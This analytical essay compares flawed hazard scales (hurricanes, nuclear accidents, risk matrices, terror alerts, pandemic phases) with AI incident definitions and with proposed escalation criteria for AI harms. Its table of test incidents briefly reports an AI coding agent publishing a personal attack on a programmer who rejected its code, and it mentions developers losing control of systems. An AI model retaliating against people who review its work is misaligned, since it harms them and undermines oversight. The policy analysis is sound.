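The Saffir–Simpson scale sorts hurricanes into five categories by maximum sustained wind speed. Category 1 starts at 74 mph and category 5 at 157 mph. The National Hurricane Center warns in *Saffir-Simpson Hurricane Wind Scale* that the scale does not account for tornadoes, flooding from rain, or storm surge (seawater pushed ashore by wind). Muller, Idzik and colleagues (2026) found in *Continental United States direct Atlantic tropical cyclone fatalities* that rain flooding caused 36% of direct deaths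 from hurricanes and tropical storms on the US mainland between 1963 and 2024, and surge caused another 33%.

The Saffir-Simpson hurricane scale originally covered storm surge as well as wind. Herbert Saffir, an engineer, and Robert Simpson, a director of the National Hurricane Center, developed it in the early 1970s and gave each category an expected surge height. The surge in several later storms came nowhere near the expected height.

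| Hurricane | Category at landfall | Surge expected for that category | Actual peak surge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charley, 2004 | 4 | 13–18 feet | 6–8 feet |
| Katrina, 2005 | 3 | 9–12 feet | About 28 feet |
| Ike, 2008 | 2 | 6–8 feet | 15–20 feet |

Charley had the surge of a category 2 hurricane, and Ike had the surge of a category 4. Wind speed alone predicts surge badly because surge also depends on the storm's width, speed and direction, and on the slope of the seabed near the coast. Katrina was a huge category 5 hurricane over the Gulf the day before landfall, and the water it had piled up didn't subside when the wind weakened. Katrina killed 1,392 people by the hurricane center's revised count, down from its earlier estimate of 1,500 or more. Many died directly or indirectly because of the surge, according to Security Magazine.

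In 2010 the US weather agency, NOAA, removed the surge figures and renamed the scale the Saffir-Simpson Hurricane Wind Scale (NOAA, 2010). Pierce (2010) explained in *New Saffir-Simpson Hurricane Wind Scale Is Implemented for the 2010 Hurricane Season* that surge depends on a combination of factors unique to each storm and place. The change stopped the scale from giving people wrong information about surge, but it left the category, the one number everybody hears, with no information about the hazards that cause most hurricane deaths.

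Sandy exposed a different weakness in October 2012. It was still as strong as a category 1 hurricane when it reached New Jersey, but it had no category because shortly before landfall it had lost the warm core that makes a storm tropical. Under its rules at the time, the hurricane center issued no hurricane warnings for New Jersey or New York. Sandy directly killed 72 people in the United States, 41 of them through storm surge. The following year, the weather service changed its rules so that hurricane warnings could stay in force for a storm that was no longer tropical.

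In September 2024 Helene hit Florida as a category 4 hurricane and moved inland unusually fast. The official report, *Hurricane Helene* (Hagen, Cangialosi and colleagues, 2025), estimates that it had weakened to a tropical storm, below category 1, by the time it was near Macon in central Georgia. Three hours later, floods and landslides were destroying towns in the southern Appalachians. At least 250 people died in all. According to 828newsNOW, an earlier version of the report listed 85 direct deaths in North Carolina, 77 from freshwater flooding and 8 from wind. Someone in the mountains who judged the danger by the storm's category would have thought the worst was over.

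NOAA's main remedy has been to issue separate warnings about water. In 2010 the hurricane center was considering a storm-surge warning, but a decision was still two or three years away (Claims Journal, 2010). The warnings began in 2017 (Brennan, Pope and Brown, *Recent Trends in U.S. Tropical Cyclone Fatalities*). By then surge was no longer the leading cause of death. It had caused 49% of direct deaths from 1963 to 2012 (American Meteorological Society), but it caused only about a tenth in the decade from 2013, when rain flooding caused nearly 60% (Lowry).

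Chance, rather than the new warnings, could explain much of the fall in surge deaths. Muller and colleagues found that only 3% of storms had more than one surge death, compared with 10% for freshwater flooding. The surge total therefore depends on a few very deadly storms, and a single decade contains hardly any. Hurricane Ian alone caused 41 of the 50 surge deaths in the later period.

Others want to replace the scale. In 2021 Nadia Bloemendaal and colleagues proposed a Tropical Cyclone Severity Scale, which rates wind, surge and rain separately. The storm's overall rating is at least the highest of the three, and it goes up another level when two of the hazards are severe. On such a scale, Helene would have kept a high rating after its wind dropped, because of its rain.

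The existing scale still has advantages. Forecasters can measure wind speed from an aircraft while a storm is at sea, and the wind rating means the same thing everywhere. Surge and rain differ from one valley or bay to the next, so with a combined rating of 5, people in the mountains and on the coast would get the same warning when they need to respond differently. Separate local warnings solve that problem better than a new overall number, provided that people heed them as well as the category.

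### No room above level 7

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) introduced the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES) in 1990. Levels 4 to 7 are for accidents, from one with local consequences at level 4 to a "major accident" at level 7. Scientific American's *Nuclear Mishap or Meltdown?* explains that officials choose a level based on the effects on people and the environment outside the plant, the damage inside it, and how well the layers of safety systems worked. Each level is meant to be roughly ten times as severe as the one below.

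Only two accidents have reached level 7, Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima in 2011. Japan's regulator first rated Fukushima at level 4, then at 5 and, a month after the accident began, at 7. It estimated the release at the equivalent of 770,000 terabecquerels of iodine-131 (a terabecquerel is a trillion radioactive decays per second), against about 5.2 million for Chernobyl. But after the move to level 7, news outlets around the world ran headlines saying that Fukushima was as bad as Chernobyl. Level 7 starts at several tens of thousands of terabecquerels. If it started at 50,000 and the scale continued upward, with each level starting at ten times the one below, Fukushima would be at level 8 and Chernobyl at level 9.

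David Smythe, in *Nuclear accidents*, proposed a scale with no top. Like the Palermo scale for asteroids, it is logarithmic and has no steps. The magnitude of an accident is

*M* = log₁₀(20 × *R*)

where *R* is the radioactivity released into the air in terabecquerels, adjusted for how dangerous each substance is to breathe. Smythe calculated 8.0 for Chernobyl and 7.5 for Fukushima, so by this measure Chernobyl released about three times as much.

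Smythe's magnitude of 7.9 for Three Mile Island, which INES puts at level 5, is much harder to accept. It implies a release almost as large as Chernobyl's. The official inquiry estimated that about 15 curies (0.6 terabecquerels) of iodine-131 escaped, which gives a magnitude of about 1. Most of what escaped was xenon and krypton, which do far less harm when inhaled. Smythe argues that the US authorities suppressed evidence of the accident's severity, citing studies that found more cancer nearby. An objective formula can still give a doubtful result if people disagree about its input.

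Economic cost provides another check on INES. Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette (2015), in *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings*, collected 174 nuclear accidents between 1946 and 2014 and estimated what each had cost in 2013 dollars, counting $6 million for each death. Only 72 of the accidents had an INES level. They fitted a straight line to these:

log₁₀(cost in millions of dollars) = 0.64 + 0.43 × INES level

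Each additional level multiplied the cost of an accident by about 2.7, instead of ten. On that trend, a level 7 accident should cost about $4.5 billion. Fukushima cost about 35 times as much, which would put it at level 10.6. Accidents at levels 3 and 4 didn't differ significantly in cost.

INES was never meant to measure cost, as Wheatley and colleagues acknowledge. An accident's cost depends on things like land prices and how many people the government decides to move. Wheatley and colleagues estimate that Fukushima cost roughly five times as much as Chernobyl, while Smythe estimates that Chernobyl's radioactive release was three times Fukushima's. To add levels 8 and 9 to INES, the IAEA would therefore have to decide what the scale should measure.

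Grouping the largest accidents together at the top of the scale matters most to people who study the statistics. Fukushima accounts for almost 60% of the cost of all 174 accidents, so the grouping conceals most of the harm. Wheatley and colleagues also found signs that the four largest releases belong to a separate group of runaway accidents, larger than the pattern of smaller ones would predict. The finding was only just statistically significant (p = 0.04), and it relies on Smythe's magnitudes, including the doubtful one for Three Mile Island.

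The top level of INES, level 7, may be high enough for the public. The IAEA designed the scale to explain events promptly, and nobody near a reactor would behave differently if the scale went up to level 9 and an accident were rated there instead of at level 7. The agency has kept the seven levels.

Seismologists had a similar problem and did replace their scale. Charles Richter's 1935 scale has no official maximum, but its readings level off above about magnitude 7. It measures the size of fairly rapid seismic waves, and a very large earthquake releases most of its extra energy in slower ones. Later scales based on slower waves had the same fault at higher magnitudes. One of them gave about 8.3 to both the 1906 San Francisco earthquake and the 1960 Chilean earthquake, the largest ever recorded.

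In 1979 Thomas Hanks and Hiroo Kanamori introduced *moment magnitude*, which starts from the physical size of the earthquake. Seismologists multiply the area of the fault that slipped by the distance it slipped and the stiffness of the rock. The result, *M*₀, is the seismic moment, measured in newton-metres, and the magnitude is

*M* = ⅔ × (log₁₀ *M*₀ − 9.1).

On the newer moment magnitude scale, the 1960 Chile earthquake, with a seismic moment of about 2 × 10²³ newton-metres, rates 9.5, and the 1906 San Francisco earthquake rates 7.9. The difference of 1.6 means that the Chile earthquake released about 250 times as much energy. The new scale agrees closely with Richter's for moderate earthquakes, so people could keep using the familiar numbers. Seismologists could change scales this way because they agreed on what they were trying to measure. Nuclear experts and the people who rate AI incidents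 don't have that agreement.

### Categories too coarse to rank risks

A *risk matrix* is a grid with likelihood along one side, severity along the other, and a rating such as low, medium or high in each cell. Companies and governments use these grids to decide which risks to deal with first. In 2008 the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox proved that using them can lead to worse decisions than choosing at random.

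*Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) repeats one of Cox's examples, which uses a US military safety standard. One machine leaks an ounce of fuel five times an hour, and another leaks 10 pounds once a week. Both leaks are arguably frequent enough for the top likelihood rating, but the standard treats a one-ounce leak as negligible, so the first machine gets a medium rating and the second gets a high one. Yet the first machine leaks 52.5 pounds a week, more than five times as much as the second.

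A matrix is worse than chance only if it is wrong more often than right, so a single reversal like this isn't enough. A matrix can be wrong that often when the more severe risks are also the less likely ones. Suppose a company calls a risk likely if its yearly chance is above 50%, and large if it would cost more than $50 million. The company rates a risk high if it is both likely and large, medium if it is only one of these, and low if it is neither.

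| Risk | Chance in a year | Loss if it happens | Rating | Expected yearly loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | $15 million | Medium | $9 million |
| B | 40% | $35 million | Low | $14 million |
| C | 10% | $65 million | Medium | $6.5 million |

B is the worst risk but has the lowest rating, so the matrix ranks it incorrectly against both A and C. Tossing a coin for each comparison would be right half the time on average.

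Eight to Late (2009), a blog that works through Cox's proof, stresses that the result depends on a negative correlation between likelihood and severity. If the two are unrelated, a matrix does better than chance, though it still makes mistakes. Most hazards have the negative correlation, since small accidents are nearly always more common than large ones.

A risk matrix can obscure large differences between risks even if it never ranks two of them in the wrong order. If each likelihood and severity band covers a factor of ten, two risks in the same cell can differ a hundredfold in expected loss. Cox estimated that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than 10% of randomly chosen pairs of risks.

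Cox also derived rules for designing a better matrix, such as never placing a low-rated cell beside a high-rated one. These rules prevent the worst reversals, but a matrix that follows them still has the Torino scale's problem with cases close to a boundary.

Julian Talbot (2018), a practitioner who defends risk matrices, concedes that they can mislead when the people using them are inexperienced, biased or pursuing an agenda. The case for them is that most organisations have no better numbers, and discussing where to place a risk on the grid may bring out information that nobody had written down. That is a good reason to hold the discussion, but the company in the example above already had a probability and a cost for each risk, and lost information by converting them to words. Anyone who has such estimates should multiply them instead of using a matrix.

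### A fixed line in a growing economy

In the late 1990s NOAA began publishing a count of US weather disasters that each caused at least $1 billion in damage. The count's web page became one of the agency's most popular, and politicians cited the count as evidence of climate change. The average rose from 3.3 disasters a year in the 1980s to 23 a year in 2020–25, according to *US billion-dollar weather and climate disasters are occurring more frequently*.

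At first NOAA didn't adjust its list of billion-dollar disasters for inflation, so a storm that cost $600 million in 1985 would not count, while an identical one could qualify 20 years later. In 2011, after criticism, NOAA began converting past losses into current dollars using the consumer price index. This corrected for rising prices but not for growth in the number of people and buildings, which means the same hurricane on the same track now destroys more.

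The political scientist Roger Pielke Jr. (2024), in *Scientific integrity and U.S. “Billion Dollar Disasters”*, argued that NOAA's count of billion-dollar disasters couldn't support the claims the agency based on it. NOAA's estimate for Hurricane Andrew, which hit Florida in 1992, was $58.9 billion in 2023 dollars. Also adjusting for growth in population and wealth gives $119.9 billion. In Pielke's view, evidence of a change in the weather should come from weather records, not losses.

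Pielke also found that outsiders couldn't check the figures. Between two versions of the dataset about seven months apart, ten past disasters appeared and three disappeared without explanation. For Hurricane Idalia in 2023, official insured losses came to about $310 million by mid-November, but NOAA put the total cost at $3.6 billion, almost 12 times as much. The hurricane center used to estimate total losses by doubling insured losses. The number of disasters costing $1–2 billion was fairly steady until 2007 and then jumped, which made Pielke suspect a change in accounting.

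Pielke's own analysis had a flaw, though. He calculated that the average loss per disaster had fallen by about 80% since 1980 as a share of US gross domestic product (GDP), and took this as a sign that disasters were becoming less of a burden. Blair Fix (2025), in *Roger Pielke Jr.’s Appallingly Bad Analysis of Billion Dollar Disasters*, replied that the $1 billion line had been shrinking relative to GDP, so smaller and smaller disasters qualified and pulled the average down.

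A fixed line can create both trends. Suppose an economy of $10 trillion has three disasters a year, costing $4 billion, $1 billion and $0.5 billion. Two of them count, with an average cost of 0.025% of GDP. Then the economy doubles to $20 trillion, and the same disasters cost $8 billion, $2 billion and $1 billion. Now all three count, and their average cost is 0.018% of GDP. The count has risen by half and the average has fallen by more than a quarter, although the three disasters together still cost the same share of GDP.

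Fix repeated the analysis with a threshold set at about 0.008% of GDP. The average loss then showed no trend, but the number of disasters still rose. Total losses rose slightly as a share of GDP, though not quite significantly (p = 0.06). Fix suggests that climate change or house prices rising faster than incomes could explain this, and doesn't try to decide between them.

Economic growth alone probably can't explain the whole rise in NOAA's count. After inflation, the US economy grew about 2.2-fold between the mid-1980s and the early 2020s. If losses grew in proportion and their sizes follow a power law with a tail exponent of 1, the count would have risen from 3.3 to about 7 a year. With an exponent of 1.5, it would have reached about 11, less than half the actual 23. Changes in weather, accounting and where people build could all have contributed to the rest, but the count doesn't measure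 their separate effects.

Adam Smith, the NOAA scientist in charge of the dataset, said that Pielke's paper contained several misunderstandings. But in a statement that Revkin published, NOAA said it was working to include data on exposure and vulnerability. Then, on 8 May 2025, the agency announced that it would retire the product and make no updates beyond 2024 (NOAA's *Billion Dollar Weather and Climate Disasters*, 2025). It cited "evolving priorities, statutory mandates, and staffing changes", according to CBS News' *NOAA ending its "billion-dollar disasters" database*.

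Climate Central, a non-profit research group, took over the work with Smith as lead scientist and the same method. It counted 23 disasters in 2025, the third-highest total on record (Climate Central's *2025 in review*). Its *U.S. Billion-Dollar Weather and Climate Disasters* puts the total since 1980 at 453 by September 2026, at a cost of more than $3.2 trillion, and attributes the rise partly to growing exposure and vulnerability. Climate Central has also set out to add disasters that cost as little as $100 million, which would let researchers choose their own threshold, including one that moves with GDP.

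The unadjusted count is the right one for some purposes. An emergency agency has to respond to every disaster, whether it results from a stronger storm or a bigger town, and the agency can tell from the count that it will need more staff. People went wrong when they used the same count to judge whether the weather itself was getting worse.

### An alarm that never fell below yellow

In March 2002, six months after the attacks of 11 September, the US government introduced a colour-coded scale for the threat of terrorism. It had five levels: green (low), blue (guarded), yellow (elevated), orange (high) and red (severe). Officials set the level by judging how credible, specific and imminent the threats were.

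The national level never fell below yellow in the nine years the system lasted. It rose to orange five times, all before February 2004, for about three months in total. After that, officials raised it only for particular places or industries. They raised it to red once, in August 2006, for flights from Britain after police there uncovered a plot to blow up airliners. The level for air travel then stayed at orange until the system ended.

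Officials had little reason to lower the threat level. If they lowered it to blue and an attack followed, they would take the blame, while leaving it at yellow did them no measurable harm. The system also had no fixed criteria that would have forced a reduction. Travellers heard the same warning in airports for years but couldn't act on it because it didn't tell them what to look for. A task force that reviewed the system in 2009 found that the public had lost confidence in it.

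The scale was more useful to police forces and airports, which could attach specific measures to each colour. The threat may also have been high throughout the period, in which case yellow was accurate, but people have no reason to change what they do if the level stays the same whatever happens.

The National Terrorism Advisory System replaced the colours in April 2011. It has only two alert levels, "elevated" and "imminent", and each alert describes the threat and has an expiry date. An alert ends unless officials decide to extend it, which reverses the old incentive.

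The new system had the opposite problem, because its bar for an alert was so high that the department issued none in the early years. In December 2015 the department added a third form, the "bulletin", for general trends that didn't justify an alert. For several years it issued one bulletin after another, some of which described much the same threat as the last. But the expiry dates did have an effect, since a bulletin lapsed in March 2020 and the department didn't issue another until January 2021.

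### A pandemic scale without severity

In 2009 the World Health Organization (WHO) described the danger of pandemic flu in six phases. The higher phases depended on how far a new virus was spreading between people:

- phase 4 meant sustained outbreaks in a community
- phase 5 meant such outbreaks in at least two countries in one WHO region
- phase 6, a pandemic, meant outbreaks in a second region as well.

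The WHO's pandemic phases measured how widely a flu virus had spread, not how ill it made people. A mild flu and one as deadly as the 1918 flu would both reach phase 6 once they had spread widely enough.

A new strain of H1N1 flu, known as swine flu, tested the phases almost as soon as WHO had revised them. WHO declared phase 4 on 27 April 2009, phase 5 two days later and phase 6 on 11 June. By then it had reports of nearly 30,000 cases and 144 deaths from 74 countries. In the speech declaring phase 6, its director-general, Margaret Chan, described the pandemic as moderate, but the phase triggered action. Some European governments had vaccine contracts that took effect at phase 6. France ordered 94 million doses, vaccinated about 6 million people and cancelled much of the order.

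A team led by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention later estimated that the 2009 H1N1 virus killed about 150,000 to 575,000 people in its first year. WHO estimated at the time that ordinary flu killed 250,000 to 500,000 people a year, so the pandemic's death toll was similar to that of a normal flu season. But about 80% of those who died in the pandemic were under 65, whereas ordinary flu mostly kills older people. Each pandemic death therefore took away more years of life on average, and even if the scale had included severity, its designers would have had to decide whether to count those lost years.

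Critics accused WHO of exaggerating the danger of the 2009 H1N1 pandemic, perhaps under the influence of vaccine manufacturers. In 2011, an independent committee led by Harvey Fineberg cleared WHO of that charge but criticised it for not providing a consistent measure of severity.

WHO's defence was that it couldn't have known the virus's severity in time. The first reports from Mexico covered mainly people ill enough to go to hospital, which made the virus look far deadlier than it was. Finding the true death rate required estimating how many people had caught it and recovered at home, which took months. WHO could observe the extent of spread within days. If the virus had turned out to be dangerous, waiting for a good estimate of severity could have delayed the vaccine by a whole season.

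This justifies acting before the severity is clear, but not leaving severity out of the scale permanently. WHO could have published a provisional severity rating and revised it as data came in, which is close to what it later did. In 2013 it reduced the number of phases to four and told countries to base their response on their own risk assessments. In 2017 it introduced a way to assess separately how easily a flu virus spreads, how serious the illness is, and how much strain it puts on society.

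### One alarm or none

WHO's director-general can also declare a "public health emergency of international concern", a legal alarm for all kinds of health threats. The International Health Regulations, the treaty that created it, define this as an extraordinary event that threatens other countries through the international spread of disease and may need a coordinated response. Until 2025 the alarm had only one level.

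The World Health Organization (WHO) could only declare an international emergency or not, which made the decision on COVID-19 harder. An emergency committee met on 22 and 23 January 2020 and was evenly divided over whether to advise a declaration. The committee found this choice too restrictive and asked WHO to consider adding an intermediate level of alert. It met again a week later and advised a declaration, which WHO made on 30 January.

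WHO declared its highest formal level of alarm over COVID-19 in January 2020, but many governments did little until March, after WHO called the outbreak a pandemic on the 11th. That word had no legal force under the International Health Regulations. WHO had used the same formal alarm for outbreaks of Ebola and polio that posed little danger to most countries, so governments couldn't tell from the January declaration alone that COVID-19 was a much greater threat.

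Countries agreed in 2024 to add a second level, the "pandemic emergency", and it came into force for most of them on 19 September 2025. It applies to an infectious disease that already meets the test for an international emergency and that also meets four further conditions, which are, in brief:

- wide spread to and within multiple countries
- more illness than health systems can cope with
- substantial social or economic disruption
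- a need for rapid international action involving whole governments and societies.

For the first three conditions, a high risk is enough. WHO can therefore declare a pandemic emergency before hospitals are overwhelmed, which avoids a common fault of thresholds based on harm. The definition includes severity indirectly, through the strain on health systems, much as the OECD defines an AI disaster by a community's capacity to cope. But the new level is above the existing one, and the committee of January 2020 had wanted one below it. In a similar outbreak, experts who thought it too early to declare an emergency would still have no lower level of alert to recommend.

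### The same faults in AI definitions

Current AI definitions contain each of these faults. The fixed threshold is the fault most certain to get worse. At 3% inflation, the $1 billion threshold in the three state laws will lose half its real value in about 23 years. Growth in AI use matters more, because it pushes more incidents over the threshold even if AI becomes no more dangerous.

| Fault | Hazard scale | AI definition with the same fault |
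|---|---|---|
| Measures the wrong quantity | Saffir–Simpson | California, New York and Illinois require a report of lost control over a model only after a death or injury, however much control the developer lost |
| No room at the top | INES | "Catastrophic risk" in the same three laws covers 51 casualties and 5 million alike |
| Coarse categories | Risk matrices | MIT's tracker has five levels for each type of harm, so incidents of very different size can share a rating |
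| Fixed line, growing exposure | Billion-dollar disasters | The three state laws don't adjust their figures of 50 people and $1 billion for inflation or for growth in AI use |
| Alarm that never falls | Colour-coded terror alert | OpenAI compares a model's help with biological threats to the tools of 2021, so once models pass the threshold, nearly every later one will too |
| Severity left out | 2009 flu phases | The "control incident" of NIST, NSA and CISA covers harmless and disastrous breaches alike, and the agencies have left severity scores for future work |
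| Yes-or-no alarm | WHO's emergency before 2025 | The EU's AI Act has one label, "serious incident", for a single death and for a disaster that kills thousands |

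## Harm spread over many small cases

A chatbot can harm thousands of people separately over many months, and somebody has to decide whether that is one incident or thousands. People who rate hurricanes and reactor accidents rarely face this question, because those events mostly come one at a time. Current law gives little help. The EU's AI Act defines "serious incident" but not "incident", as the European Commission acknowledges in its draft guidance. The laws in California and New York don't define the word either, according to Sidhu and colleagues, who list it as an open problem whether repeats of the same failure should count once or many times. The OECD's definition allows an incident to be a "series of events" but doesn't specify what makes separate events a series.

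### The same harm, counted three ways

Suppose AI software causes 1,000 serious injuries in a year. They could all happen in one night. Or one software fault could injure a single patient at each of 1,000 hospitals over several months. Or the software could injure about three people a day all year, with no identifiable fault. The table shows how four kinds of threshold would treat each version, assuming the injuries meet all the other conditions.

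| Threshold | All in one night | One fault, 1,000 hospitals | Three a day, no known fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| California: more than 50 casualties in a single incident | Crossed | Probably not crossed | Not crossed |
| EU AI Act: one serious injury | Crossed once | Crossed 1,000 times | Crossed whenever someone can show that the AI caused an injury |
| A rule that adds up cases with the same cause | Crossed | Crossed | Nothing to add up |
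| An alarm for abnormal increases | Triggered | Triggered | Silent |

The July 2025 draft of SB 53, which also counted a single scheme or course of conduct, might have covered the 1,000 hospitals.

If the result depends on how cases are grouped, companies have a reason to choose the grouping that suits them. A developer could log one failure separately for each country or software version and keep every entry below California's threshold. In the EU, it would have a reason to combine cases, since one report looks better than 1,000.

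### Eight criteria and ten incidents

Gomez, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response*, the full-length version of the stress test introduced earlier, chose their eight criteria for international escalation from 27 candidates, which they took from AI laws, incident databases and other industries. An assessor works through them in order:

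1. Was AI a cause? If not, discard the incident.
2. Is the system in scope? Some laws exclude military uses, for example.
3. Has a model given expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, has someone stolen the weights of a dangerous model, or has a developer lost control of its system? If so, escalate without waiting for harm.
4. Is the incident part of a pattern? If so, assess the whole group together.
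5. Has harm in any one category reached level 4 ("Severe") or 5 ("Catastrophic") on MIT's scale? If so, escalate.
6. Has the incident caused harm in two or more countries, or is it spreading in a way that needs international action? If so, escalate.
7. Will irreversible harm in one country have consequences in others? If so, escalate.
8. Was it a near miss that could have been severe and could happen to other systems? If so, issue an alert.

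The researchers then ran ten incidents through the criteria.

| Incident | Result | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| State-backed hackers used Anthropic's Claude Code to spy on critical infrastructure in several countries | Escalate | Level 4 harm |
| Users of the social network X made sexualised images of real people with its chatbot, Grok | Escalate | Harm in at least twelve jurisdictions |
| Security researchers got into the database of Moltbook, a platform for AI agents, in under three minutes | Alert | Near miss |
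| Chatbot users suffered psychological harm | Escalate | Harm across borders, some of it irreversible |
| An AI coding agent published a personal attack on a programmer who had rejected its code | Alert | Little harm, but severe if many agents did it |
| Indian authorities stopped an alleged plot to use the poison ricin | Discard | No confirmed use of AI |
| Israel's military reportedly used AI to choose targets in Gaza | Discard | Military use |
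| OpenAI didn't alert police to a user's violent chats, and the user later carried out a school shooting in Canada | Discard | AI didn't cause the shooting |
| Russian military intelligence used AI to mass-produce fake news | Escalate | Level 4 to 5 as a group |
| A network linked to Russian military intelligence filled the web with disinformation for AI models to learn from | Escalate | Level 4 to 5 as a group |

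Some of these results are debatable. Gomez and colleagues discarded the Israeli case because it was military, although their second criterion doesn't exclude any field and they rated the harm at level 5. The last incident is part of the one before it, so the sample contains nine separate cases.

The exercise led them to four design patterns that cause regulators to miss incidents:

- *Waiting for confirmed harm.* A developer can see that someone has stolen its model but usually can't see what the thief does with it.
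- *Assessing each incident on its own.* A thousand small cases with the same cause never add up to a large one.
- *Writing thresholds in legal terms.* The AI Act covers breaches of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights. To apply this in an emergency, a developer would need a list of those obligations, a test for breaching each one, and signs of a breach that it could detect in its own data.
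- *Treating continuous harm as an event.* Some harms have no start or end, so there is never a particular incident to report.

### Three million images that rated level 3

In late December 2025, people on X began asking Grok to undress people in photographs that others had posted. Genevieve Oh, a deepfake researcher, analysed the images Grok's account posted over 24 hours in early January. About 6,700 an hour were sexually suggestive or "nudifying", according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026). The five other leading sites for sexualised deepfakes averaged 79 an hour (Fortune, 2026).

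The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a non-profit watchdog, randomly sampled 20,000 of the 4.6 million images that Grok made in 11 days. It estimated that just over 3 million were sexualised, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children, according to The Independent. A more conservative review by The New York Times (2026) estimated that at least 1.8 million were sexualised images of women.

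Gomez and colleagues describe 6,700 an hour as the peak, but CCDH's total averages about 11,400 an hour. CCDH and Oh used different methods and definitions, so a regulator who used one figure as a baseline for the other would find a change that never happened.

The number of incidents is just as uncertain. The AI Incident Database lists the whole episode as one incident. The OECD's monitor has at least two entries for it, *Grok AI Generated Millions of Non-Consensual Sexualized Images, Including Minors* (2026) and *Grok AI Generates Millions of Harmful Deepfake Images, Triggers Global Outrage* (2026), and both give the same total. The first entry describes all 3 million images as non-consensual, although, according to LexisNexis, CCDH did not say how many people had consented. The number of images would not matter under California's definition, which counts only deaths, serious injuries and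 property damage.

A single altered photograph might rate level 2 or 3 on MIT's scale. Gomez and colleagues assessed the images as a group, which still reached only level 3, though in several categories. The case still escalated because regulators in twelve jurisdictions had opened investigations, which met the sixth criterion. If all the victims had lived in one country, the same images might not have triggered escalation.

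Psychological harm to chatbot users was rated similarly, reaching level 3 in several categories and level 4 in none, despite reports of deaths and hospital admissions. The evidence that this harm crossed borders was also weaker. OpenAI's estimate of users in crisis is a worldwide total, and most of the documented cases come from American lawsuits and news stories. The researchers inferred from the chatbots' worldwide use that the harm was international.

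They give several reasons for the low ratings. The figures that define level 4 describe tangible losses, so they are poorly suited to distress or humiliation. The scale cannot combine several level 3 ratings, and it does not adjust for victims who are children or already ill, though the researchers would like it to. They conclude that the severity criterion is "essentially non-functional" for this kind of harm. However, they used MIT's original ten types of harm, and both cases might rate higher on the current thirteen.

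The ratings also depend heavily on judgement. Both cases are rated level 3 in the main discussion, but psychological harm is level 4 in its detailed record, and another passage rates the Grok images level 4 or 5 in aggregate. If one team can reach different ratings for the same case, a regulator and a company with opposing interests surely will. Gomez and colleagues accept that other assessors might disagree with them and recommend repeating the exercise with regulators and developers. Ten incidents, chosen partly to test unusual cases, can't show how often the criteria produce the wrong rating. Even if all ten results were correct, the true error rate could be as high as one in four.

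### Adding up cases with the same cause

Financial regulators already have a rule for small failures that keep happening. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) requires banks, insurers and other financial firms to report major computer failures and attacks. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1772* (2024), which sets the detailed thresholds, classifies an incident as major if it affects critical services and crosses at least two of six thresholds.

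| Dimension | Main ways to cross the threshold |
|---|---|
| Clients and transactions | More than 10% of the service's clients, more than 100,000 clients, or more than 10% of daily transactions |
| Reputation | Media coverage, or repeated complaints from different clients |
| Duration | More than 24 hours, or more than 2 hours of downtime for a critical service |
| Geography | An impact in two or more EU countries |
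| Data | Losses that harm the firm's business or its ability to meet regulations |
| Cost | More than €100,000 |

A successful break-in that could lead to data losses is major without a second threshold.

Smaller incidents count together as one major incident if they happen at least twice within six months, have the same apparent root cause, and jointly meet the test. Firms must check for such groups every month, though the smallest firms are exempt. The Commission reasons that repeated small failures can reveal serious weaknesses in how a firm manages risk.

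Suppose a payment app with 2 million clients goes down three times in five months because of the same software fault. Each outage lasts 50 minutes, affects 60,000 clients in one country and costs €40,000, and nobody complains or writes about it. No single outage crosses any threshold. If each outage hits different clients, the three together affect 180,000 clients and cost €120,000, which crosses two thresholds. If they hit the same 60,000 clients each time, the client threshold isn't crossed, and the result depends on whether the firm counts the outages together as 2.5 hours of downtime.

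The type of harm being added up also matters. The European Commission's (2024) parallel cybersecurity rule combines recurring incidents only to check whether they meet a threshold for financial loss. A similar rule for AI would never have picked up the Grok images, however many there were.

Gomez and colleagues would group AI incidents by three kinds of shared cause, each with its own time window:

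- 30 days for a technical cause, such as the same model or training data
- 60 days for a similar use or group of users, such as people with companion chatbots
- 90 days for the same behaviour in different models, such as flattering users.

These windows are too short for some harms. Intelligence agencies and journalists linked the Russian incidents months or years after they happened, when the windows had already closed, and the researchers have no way to reopen them. The windows are too long for common harms. If the press reports one case of harm from a flattering chatbot every two weeks on average, the chance of 90 days without a new case is about 1 in 600. The group would stay open almost indefinitely, and its total would grow until it crossed any fixed threshold.

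Any widely used product could cross the line this way. DORA's figure of 100,000 clients is 1 in 12,000 of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users, and a fault affecting that many people would probably reach two EU countries, crossing a second threshold. The Commission partly intended this, since it added the absolute figure mainly for large firms, whose failures can affect many people but only a small share of their clients.

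Adding up harm across cases works for an outage, because the outage affected every client in the total. It works badly for suicide or psychosis among chatbot users, since many of those cases would have happened anyway. Requiring a shared root cause would exclude the coincidences, but only if someone could identify them. Gomez and colleagues therefore suggest checking whether a type of interaction leads to harm at a different rate from the baseline. This amounts to adding up excess harm instead of every case.

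### Monitoring harm that never stops

Gomez and colleagues call psychological harm from chatbots a *standing condition*, meaning continuous low-level harm across a large population, with no start, end or single incident to report. Once regulators have escalated this harm, Gomez and colleagues' sixth criterion stays satisfied for as long as people in different countries use chatbots. Regulators would learn nothing new from a permanent escalation, but if they dropped the case, they might not notice the harm getting worse.

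Finance offers two models. Fraud happens every day, so financial firms compare their losses with a normal level and escalate when the losses exceed a set tolerance. The Bank of England also requires firms to set *impact tolerances*, the points at which disruption to an important service becomes intolerable. An impact tolerance is a fixed limit, whereas Gomez and colleagues mainly want a trigger that responds to abnormal changes in the rate, severity or distribution of harm. They propose three steps towards such a trigger.

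1. *Agree on categories of harm.* OpenAI estimated the share of users who show signs of psychosis or mania in a week. Anthropic studied 1.5 million conversations and found a severe potential for "disempowerment", such as a distorted view of reality, in fewer than 1 in 1,000. These figures can't be compared. If each user has ten conversations a week and 1 in 1,000 is severe, anywhere from 0.1% to 1% of users could be having severe conversations, depending on how often the same people have them.
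2. *Measure continuously.* The published figures come from one-off studies. Developers would have to settle what to measure, how often, and how to choose the sample.
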